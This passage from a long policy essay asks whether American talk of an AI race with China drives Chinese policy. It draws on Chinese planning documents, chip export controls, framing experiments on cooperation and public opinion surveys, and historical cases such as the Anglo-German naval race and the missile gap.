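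Funding and the use of computing power also suggest that China is not making a state-led push for AGI. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's scarce advanced chips into one project, as a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

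In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, add that most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that China's leaders have not made it a national goal. They also point to the government's support for open-source models. A country that expected a small lead to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to encourage its companies to give away their best work. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

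This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a government would not announce a secret project in a five-year plan. The comparison between Zhipu and OpenAI also leaves out larger Chinese companies. In February 2025 Alibaba announced it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, though American companies together spend far more.

China's limited computing power is especially hard to interpret, because the United States has been restricting it since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that an adoption strategy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data and fewer chips. China may therefore have chosen adoption partly because it lacked the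 chips for a race, in which case its aims could change if chips became plentiful.

### The case that the race is real and must be won

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known argument for racing. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that a lead of a few months could be decisive. The leader could then build weapons that make existing armies, and even nuclear deterrents, useless. He fears that dictatorship could become permanent if China led. A comfortable American lead would also let the United States slow down for safety work at the most dangerous moment.

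Aschenbrenner considered a treaty and rejected it. He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. Either side could break out of an agreement, and each would fear that the other was about to. He therefore wanted the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the technology.

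Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is a forecast of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, so evidence that China was not racing in 2025 or 2026 does not refute it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence concerns China's present aims, which could change once the technology looks more powerful. China has the engineers, electricity and industrial base to compete, and a government that waited for proof that China was racing might act too late.

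The forecast could also help make itself true. Chinese leaders can read American essays, and telling them that superintelligence will leave them defenceless gives them a reason to build it. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would require them to trust an American promise that America would no longer need to keep. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage permanently. For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union dissolved. In Wendt's terms, the phrase describes an enemy rather than a rival, and Katzke and Futerman cite it as a reason for Beijing to fear an American project.

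The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission treated the race as already under way when it made a Manhattan Project for AGI its first recommendation in 2024. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The proposal does not depend entirely on that claim, because a country might want to develop AGI first whatever its rival was doing.

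Stronger evidence comes from China itself. The State Council's 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and called for civilian advances in AI to serve the armed forces. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing AGI and to preventing its risks. The claim that China wants to lead in AI therefore restates its official policy.

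The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the company's primary objective in early 2025, and that September described superintelligence as the eventual goal. These are the ambitions of companies rather than of the Chinese government, but private companies are also doing most of the racing in America. An analyst who counts OpenAI's plans as evidence that the United States is racing should also count Alibaba's plans as evidence that China is.

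Many observers who dislike the race narrative accept that the competition is real, as Graylin does in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps even argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

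The claim that a country must win the AI race is less well supported than the claim that countries are competing. It holds only if the winner's lead lasts, and so far leads in AI have been short. Open-source models have repeatedly caught up with the best closed ones within months, a pattern oiip calls the "rubber-band dynamic". This pattern fits poorly with oiip's own view that the contest between the United States and China is first-past-the-post. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

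If that is right, racing alone is worth less than Aschenbrenner assumes, perhaps 3 rather than 5 in the example above, and beliefs about the rival matter again. The main exception is an advantage so large that the winner could use it at once. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay from 2024, challenges supporters of racing to explain how they would use it. A country that does nothing with a one-year lead will soon have a rival with the same technology, so the lead is valuable only if the country is prepared to stop its rival from catching up. Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal with China. If China refused it, the United States would have to use force or give up its advantage.

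### How China responded to the chip controls

American chip controls are the most concrete policy that the race narrative helped to justify. Werner (2024) reports in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, changing its tax incentives to encourage research, and speeding up work on its own chipmaking machines. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its domestic chip industry. Werner sees a feedback loop in which Western talk of a winner-takes-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's efforts then seem to justify the talk.

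However, the Chinese government wanted to depend less on foreign chips before the controls, and before Washington began talking about an AI race. The 2024 fund was the government's third, and the first dates from 2014. In 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan set a target of making 70 per cent of core components and materials in China within ten years.

The controls probably made an existing policy larger and more urgent. The first fund raised about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion, 47 per cent more than the first, and the third raised 344 billion, 69 per cent more than the second. The timing also fits, since the second fund came soon after the United States had cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American parts and restricted sales to Huawei. Three funds are too few to prove the link, and part of the growth may reflect the rising cost of making advanced chips.

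The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to support a policy that many of them had resisted in practice. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to use inferior domestic ones, but afterwards it had to worry about losing its supplier.

The summer of 2025 tested whether the damage was easy to undo. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, publicly citing security risks. The *Financial Times* reported that senior leaders had also taken offence at Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. If the report is right, an American official's words directly pushed Chinese policy in the opposite direction from the one he intended. The episode also fits Wendt's account, because Beijing's distrust outlasted the ban on that chip. But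 Beijing may instead have wanted to protect its own chipmakers or hold out for a better chip.

China was responding mainly to what Washington did. Controls of the same severity would have hurt just as much if officials had justified them without mentioning a race. China's response is also aimed at making chips, which it needs for cars, phones and weapons as well as AI, so it is not evidence of a race to superintelligence.

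### Whether the story has changed China's aims

Chinese specialists have noticed the American narrative as well as the controls. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Sacks told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, retold by a critic of the race narrative, but it describes the mechanism Merton's definition requires, in which the narrative weakens people in the rival country who want restraint.

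There is much less evidence that the story has changed Chinese policy on AGI. A month after the American plan appeared in July, the State Council issued detailed guidelines for AI+. They set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but did not mention AGI. Officials had presumably drafted most of the document before July, so it is weak evidence of how they reacted. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is better evidence, because they had eight months to respond. It contains one cautious phrase about AGI. Even that phrase may have been prompted more by ChatGPT than by American speeches, since the Politburo had raised the subject in 2023.

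The newest assessments disagree mainly because they define the race differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It also finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that policymakers in both countries increasingly describe AI as a matter of strategic rivalry. It classifies the contest mainly as a "latent arms race" over chips, computing power, industrial capacity and talent, and argues that calling it an arms race helps produce the competition.

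Both could be right, because China can compete hard for chips and engineers without trying to build superintelligence first. The claim that China is racing for superintelligence was probably false when Americans began to make it and, on the evidence up to late 2026, probably still is. The broader claim that China wants to lead in AI was true from the start, so it cannot be a self-fulfilling prophecy. But American policy seems to have made China pursue that aim with more urgency and less trust.

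That judgement could soon be out of date. Chinese companies already name AGI as their goal, and AI is becoming capable enough that Beijing might take superintelligence seriously even without American speeches about it. If China did start to race, it would be hard to tell whether it was responding to the race narrative, the chip controls or the technology itself. A crash programme soon after a major technical advance would suggest that the technology was the cause, while internal documents quoting American threats of permanent dominance would point to the narrative. The race itself would probably become visible before its cause did, if Beijing began to gather chips into a single national project, restrict what its scientists publish, or stop its companies from releasing their best models to the world.

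## What experiments on framing show about competition and cooperation

Researchers can isolate the effect of a story by changing the name of a laboratory game while keeping its rules and payouts the same. Any difference in how the players behave is then due to the name.

### The Wall Street Game

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested whether a game's name affects how often people cooperate. Pairs of Stanford undergraduates played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money, choosing in each round whether to cooperate. Half the students were told it was the Wall Street Game, and half were told it was the Community Game. In the first round, about one-third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game, and the gap persisted in later rounds. Most people who played the Wall Street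 Game also finished with lower totals, according to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), a guide for law teachers.

The name of the game affected students' choices far more than their dormitory advisers had predicted. The advisers had picked students they thought especially likely to cooperate or to defect, and they expected a student's reputation to matter a great deal and the name to matter little. The supposed cooperators were no more cooperative than the supposed defectors. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots as players and their instructors as forecasters, gave the same result, so the effect was not limited to American students.

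An analyst who studies a foreign leader's character could make the same mistake as the advisers by overlooking what kind of contest the leader thinks they are in. But governments have usually dealt with each other for decades, while the advisers had never seen their students play this game. Past conduct in similar disputes should be a better guide than a general reputation for being nice.

### Whether a name changes wishes or expectations

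Calling a game a "community" game might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect their partner to cooperate. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tested these explanations separately. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared in a version where only one player controlled their own action, so that player could not use the name to predict the other's choice. If the name had made people more generous, the difference should have remained, because they could still be generous to a partner who had no choice.

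The difference also vanished when one player moved first and the other responded. The second player could see the first player's move, so did not need to guess it from the game's name.

Beliefs about the other player probably mattered because the players cared about more than money. The money alone formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which such beliefs should make no difference. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 and exploiting a cooperator pays 5. Someone who would give up 2 to avoid the guilt of exploiting a partner values that outcome at only 3. That person is playing an assurance game, and will cooperate if they expect the other player to.

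A name also doesn't always push people in the same direction. In the repeated game in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more to their group when the game was called the Wall Street game. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This is weaker evidence than Ellingsen's because the researchers measured those beliefs instead of assigning them, and players who had decided to contribute may have reported hopeful beliefs to match. But both results suggest that a name affects behavior mainly by changing what people expect.

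Inspections can correct a state's mistaken beliefs about a rival but cannot remove its wish to win, so it matters which of the two a race narrative works through. If it works through beliefs, it should matter most where governments cannot see each other's moves, as with secret military programmes, and least where they can, as with published export rules. The game experiments suggest that it does work through beliefs, but they involve people who have just met, so they cannot rule out Wendt's and Mitzen's view that a long rivalry changes what states want.

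*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) fits the idea that players respond to what they can see. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more each round, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback. In the fullest statistical model, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference.

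The finding about opponents came from exploring the data after both preregistered hypotheses (those the researchers committed to in advance) had failed. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant in one version of the model but not in another. The experiment also gave every participant the same description of a race. Repeating the game with the same payoffs but calling it a joint research project would test the race narrative directly.

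### Beasts, viruses and races

Metaphors are closer to political speech than the names of games are. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. In one version crime was a beast ravaging the city, and in the other it was a virus. In one of their experiments, 71 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read about a virus. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answer, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in the two versions.

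Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers repeated the test in 2014, added a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had shifted since their first study, and reported new experiments in which the effect returned. The effect is probably small, because it depends so much on the year and on how researchers sort the answers.

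In a 2017 study of about 3,000 Americans, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau compared the metaphors of a "war" and a "race" against climate change. Participants who read about a war felt more urgency and were more willing to save energy than those who read about a race. "Race" may therefore be milder than its critics fear. But a race against climate change has no rival country, and the rival is the part of the AI story most likely to cause conflict.

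### Three messages about an arms race

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on messages about AI competition, which they published in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups each read a short news article.

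| Main message | Person quoted | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | No clear change |
| The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Less support for military investment |
| The arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | No clear change |

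Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both.

The control group had also just read an announcement that the race had begun, so the experiment measured only what a patriotic article adds to that announcement. The failure of this first message therefore does not show that race narratives are unpersuasive. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to the report, but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. Oddly, the Musk and Hawking articles warned of the same war but had different results. Hawking's appeal to humanity may have softened his warning, or the one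 clear effect among six comparisons may have been due to chance.

The most useful finding may be that people did not treat arming and cooperating as alternatives. Those who wanted a stronger American military were hardly less likely than others to want an agreement with China. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation between the two answers of only -0.05 across the full sample of 2,000 Americans, and -0.12 even among those who had read the Musk article.

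### Whether talk of China changes what Americans want

A larger test in September 2023, of 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, did include people who had read nothing about a threat. Some participants read a short summary of intelligence reports, which said that China was building a military to offset American superiority, stealing technology and subsidising its companies. Different versions attributed the reports to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. All three versions increased support for assertive policies, such as higher military spending and less scientific exchange with China.

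Yet the readers did not become significantly more likely to call China a threat. Probably most already thought so, and the text reminded them of the threat just before they answered questions about policy. This is close to how legitimation is supposed to work, with a familiar story supplying a reason for a new measure. But the text also made alarming factual claims, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information in it.

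Support for weapons depends heavily on what people believe other countries are doing. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent. One would expect this pattern from people playing an assurance game. But Gallup did not assign the two questions at random, and participants may have felt that the second one invited a different answer. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). That headline names China, but the question, as Vigers and Lall describe it, was about other nations in general.

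Naming a different enemy does not seem to have the same effect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarises a preregistered experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons was about the same whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. But neither version involved a rival building the same weapons, so the result is only weak evidence about a technology race.

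*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) also provides some experimental evidence from the Chinese side of the rivalry. Chinese citizens who learned about American protectionism became less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments found the same drop in support for cooperation on technology. Some wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. The experiments varied what people heard about American policy, not American speeches, so the findings fit the evidence from the chip controls that actions can provoke a rival even without an accompanying narrative.

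### Whether the race argument weakens support for rules

The argument that AI rules will help China has been useful in Washington, but most voters seem unmoved by it. In a March 2025 poll, a majority supported stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness, and a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 Change Research poll that made 2,702 registered voters choose between these goals. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

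The poll did not compare voters who had heard the argument about China with voters who had not, so the argument may still have lowered support. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives a rough idea of how much wording can matter. Across eight questions about federal oversight of AI, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and its questions differed in the policies they proposed as well as in their wording.

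Opinions about AI regulation can change. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a single positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. A similar experiment could show whether a message about China also lowers support.

Fear of AI does not reliably make people want restraint. In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. But in *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. They had not expected this result, and suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology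 as one their country must have. Both findings are correlations. If they reflect cause and effect, a campaign that stresses AI's power and danger could increase support for both domestic rules and new weapons. Zhang and Dafoe's one effective message, by contrast, stressed the danger of the arms race itself.

Wanting to lead in AI also seems compatible with wanting partners. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 72 per cent answered 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. Among those who named a type of organisation they would trust to run advanced AI, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or private companies, but they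 were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. Many respondents may have taken "multinational" to mean allies. Gallup found that 42 per cent of Americans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while 14 per cent wanted to do so alone.

In two small tests, imagining an imminent war did not clearly reduce people's hopes of cooperation. A forum post, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, describes a pilot with 42 people, some of whom imagined being a US president deciding whether to attack China after a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Of those who read this scenario, 38 per cent authorised the attack, but as a group they rated four kinds of US–China cooperation 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than people who had not read it. A similar test with about 40 Americans found no significant effect on attitudes to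 cooperation. Both samples are far too small to settle anything.

### From students and voters to leaders

Officials impose export controls and order missiles, so these results from the public matter only if officials respond in similar ways or have to please voters who do. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the broadest comparison of the two groups, combines 162 pairs of results from studies in which political elites and ordinary citizens received the same treatment. The two groups usually reacted in similar ways, and many differences in their opinions came from demographic traits such as sex and education rather than from the elites' expertise.

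Experience in office does not seem to protect people from framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The wording of a choice strongly affected how much risk the politicians took. They were also more inclined than other citizens to continue a failing project they had already invested in, which could make a technology race hard to leave.

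In one exception, Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz found in 2006 that military officers and students looked for different information and made different choices in the same simulated counterterrorism decision. They warned against using students to stand in for officials. Kertzer's average also covers many subjects, so the gap could be small on average but large on AI, where some officials have secret intelligence and most voters know little.

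The decisions that survey participants and presidents make may differ more than the people do. A survey participant answers alone, in a few minutes, and the answer has no consequences. A president hears from departments that disagree, can ask for evidence, and will face the consequences. These conditions could weaken the effect of a name, because the president has better ways of judging what the rival will do, or strengthen it if all the advisers start from the same narrative. Leaders also tell the race narrative themselves, which no experiment on an audience can capture.

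### One message and years of repetition

Reading one article in a survey is not much like hearing the same story since 2017. In some ways a survey exaggerates the story's effect, because participants have to pay attention, hear nobody contradict the message, and answer immediately. Effects of this kind often fade quickly. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing of television advertisements in a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect was mostly gone within about a week.

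In other ways a survey understates the effect of framing. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true after hearing it several times. Public statements also create shared knowledge. In the Wall Street Game, both players heard the name, so each could guess how it would affect the other. Similarly, a president's speech about a race reaches the rival government, which knows that everyone else has heard it. A survey that shows one person one article leaves out both the repetition and the shared knowledge, though Ellingsen's results suggest that shared knowledge may be the main way a name affects behavior.

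An experiment may also find that a story has no effect because participants have already heard it for years. In *Framing Foreign Aid*, researchers gave 2,959 Chinese participants the arguments that state media use to justify foreign aid and found no average effect. Support was already high, and the participants had probably heard the arguments many times. A message about the AI race might likewise have no effect in 2026, either because the story is unpersuasive or because everyone it could persuade already believes it.

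Presidents of both parties have given speeches about the AI race for years, but they have not persuaded everyone. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

One reason may be that Americans also hear the opposite case. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that two equally strong frames tended to cancel each other out, and that repeating a weak frame did not help it against a strong one. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to testing competing frames in this way. It gave 1,202 adults five arguments for testing AI programs before release and five against, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. Between 59 and 69 per cent found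 each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77 to 84 per cent for each supporting argument, and 79 per cent finally favoured testing. None of the opposing arguments mentioned China, so the survey did not test the race narrative.

Two frames can cancel each other out only for people who hear both. A voter who reads about Chinese competition will also read about lost jobs, fake videos and chatbots that give bad advice. An official whose whole job is to watch China hears much less about these other problems, and is more likely than the voter to help shape the next export control.

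## Past technology scares and whether the story or the power balance drove them

Historians can't change the story while holding the power balance fixed, the way a laboratory researcher can rename a game and keep its payoffs the same. Governments that talk about a race usually face a rival with real ships, missiles or factories, and those may have caused both the talk and the policy.

### The case that the story is only a symptom

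In his history of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta, Thucydides considered the truest cause to be the growth of Athenian power and the fear it produced in Sparta. He distinguished this cause, which he thought people talked about least, from the complaints each side made in public.

Realists, the scholars who explain international politics mainly by power, still argue this way. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Because a state cannot know what its neighbour will want in ten years, it fears the neighbour roughly in proportion to its strength. That fear is stronger across a shared border than across a wide sea. On this view, leaders describe the danger in terms their public understands, but they would arm even if they had never heard of a technology race.

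Domestic interests explain the rest. Admirals want ships and shipbuilders want orders, so both repeat any story that helps them get what they want, but they would lobby even without such a story.

The realist explanation better accounts for why monarchies, democracies and Communist dictatorships have all told similar stories about rising rivals, which would be odd if the stories came from each country's own culture and politics. It also makes different predictions from the view that stories matter in their own right.

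| | If power and interests drive events | If the story has its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| When alarm rises | As the rival grows stronger | Before the rival grows stronger, or far out of proportion |
| Which rivals cause alarm | Any with enough strength and reach | Some, but not others of similar strength and reach |
| What happens when better information arrives | Policy changes to match it | Policy continues, with the old reason or a new one |

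A wrong estimate of a rival's strength does not by itself count against realism, because governments act on what they believe about the balance of power, and an honest guess can be wrong. The useful evidence is how officials filled the gaps in what they knew and whether they changed course once they knew more.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battle fleet, with Britain as the intended opponent. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted two large German warships for every three British ones. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) describes the fleet as a means of making Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

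The historian Matthew Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German naval race a mirage*, argues that Britain was responding to real German power. Tirpitz reckoned that 60 German battleships would force Britain to keep at least 90, more than it could afford or crew. Britain was also badly placed to fight Germany, because it had built its main naval harbours and forts to fight France, and much of its poorly defended east coast was closer to German naval bases than to British ones. After Japan destroyed the Russian fleet in 1904–5, Germany was the obvious danger.

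Other historians think that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more, and that the Admiralty used public fear of Germany to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann answers that Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships by August 1914 and stationed its modern battle fleet facing Germany. That is good evidence about the last years before the war but weaker about 1904. 1914-1918-online finds that threats other than Germany shaped British shipbuilding until some time after 1906.

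The United States was building a large battle fleet in the same years, and British governments did little to prepare against it. The American fleet was 3,000 miles away, and Britain had already settled its main quarrels with Washington. Those facts explain well enough why Britain worried more about the German navy, without relying on a story that cast Germans as enemies and Americans as kin.

The balance of power is a weaker explanation for why Germany built the fleet. Germany lay between France and Russia, and its army needed the money. A fleet strong enough to alarm Britain but too weak to beat it was likely to push Britain towards France and Russia, and it did. Many of the fleet's supporters believed that a great nation had to have a great navy. They found support in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890) by the American officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, which Kaiser Wilhelm II said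 he was trying to learn by heart. The bargain between landowners and industry that Jack Snyder describes could also explain the fleet, but that bargain needed a story that voters would accept.

British suspicion of Germany may also have preceded the German naval buildup. Longson (2014) traces the popular idea of a German menace to quarrels over colonies between 1896 and 1903, when the German fleet was still small. The narrative explanation predicts alarm before a rival becomes strong, but disputes over colonies are also conflicts of interest.

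### "We want eight and we won't wait"

In early 1909 the Admiralty warned ministers that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts ahead of schedule. These were a new type of large, heavily armed warship that made older battleships obsolete. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912, but now they feared it would have 17, and possibly 21, against 18 for Britain. Campaigners demanded eight new ships in 1909, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill argued in the cabinet for four.

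Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", with some reason. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a company that made naval guns, had been telling the Admiralty about the growth of the German armaments firm Krupp. *The Economist* complained in 1912, in an article reprinted in New Zealand as *"Economist" Reminiscent*, that regular panics had become part of the business of selling battleships.

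But Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, finds that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner and had better sources. Its attaché in Berlin reported that two ships of the 1909 programme had gone to shipyards at least six months early. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer at the arms company Vickers, walked across the ice outside a shipyard in Danzig and saw work under way on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. Dawson's company also stood to gain from a scare, but in March Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that he had promised the contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price.

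The Admiralty wrongly assumed that because Germany had started the ships early, it would finish them early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months for a large warship, partly because the armour often arrived late. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, fewer than even the original forecast.

The error affected how many ships Britain ordered in 1909. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economisers had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. The last four were "contingent" ships, which the government had taken power to order in addition to the first four. In a question recorded in Hansard (1911), the record of Parliament, the MP Robert Harcourt reminded ministers that the prime minister had said they took this power only because Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts instead of 13. But when the government confirmed the order in July 1909, it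 pointed to Austrian and Italian shipbuilding.

Seligmann thinks the Admiralty consistently put the worst interpretation on its intelligence, but calls this prudent, because Tirpitz had just done what he had always denied doing. John Fisher, the head of the navy, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". The Admiralty filled the gap in the evidence with an image of a deceitful Germany, which Germany had helped to create. Churchill wrote after the war that he and Lloyd George had been right about the numbers but wrong about where Europe was heading.

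### German fears of a second Copenhagen

In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen and seized the fleet of neutral Denmark to keep it from Napoleon. The story later alarmed Germans, many of whom expected the Royal Navy to do the same to their fleet at Kiel. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) made this fear familiar to historians.

Several British newspapers encouraged German fears of an attack in late 1904 by suggesting that Britain destroy the German fleet before it grew. Fisher reportedly proposed something similar to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. The Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack, and Fisher may have wanted the Germans to hear the rumour. The Kaiser took the threat seriously enough to order quiet preparations for a British attack in the spring. His staffs also worked on a plan to seize Danish territory and keep British ships out of the Baltic.

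The Royal Navy could have destroyed the German fleet, so Germany's fear had some basis in the balance of power. But the belief that Britain intended to do so came largely from an old war and some reckless talk, and it led the German government to plan an attack on a neutral country. A frightening story can also restrain a government that expects to lose. The same fear later made the Kaiser more careful, and when France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco in 1906, he gave way partly because he thought his artillery and navy were not ready for war.

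Britain comfortably won its naval race with Germany. By August 1914 it had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. The war began with a crisis in the Balkans, and 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to fight. But the race reduced trust between the two countries. Losing the race also added to German leaders' fear that Germany was losing its place among the leading powers, which made them more willing to take risks in July 1914.

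### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, in August 1957, two months before it launched Sputnik. For the next four years, many Americans believed that the Soviets were building these missiles much faster than the United States and might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

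Official forecasts seemed to support him. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, noted in a White House memorandum that, according to the 1958 estimate, the Soviets could have as many as 500 ICBMs by 1962, or possibly 1961. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of declassified CIA material, reprints the lower forecast that American intelligence agencies agreed on in February 1960, next to the number of launchers that later analysis found.

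| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Ignorance explains much of the error. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the missile test sites but little of the territory where the Soviets might have deployed missiles, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also lied about production, announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him.

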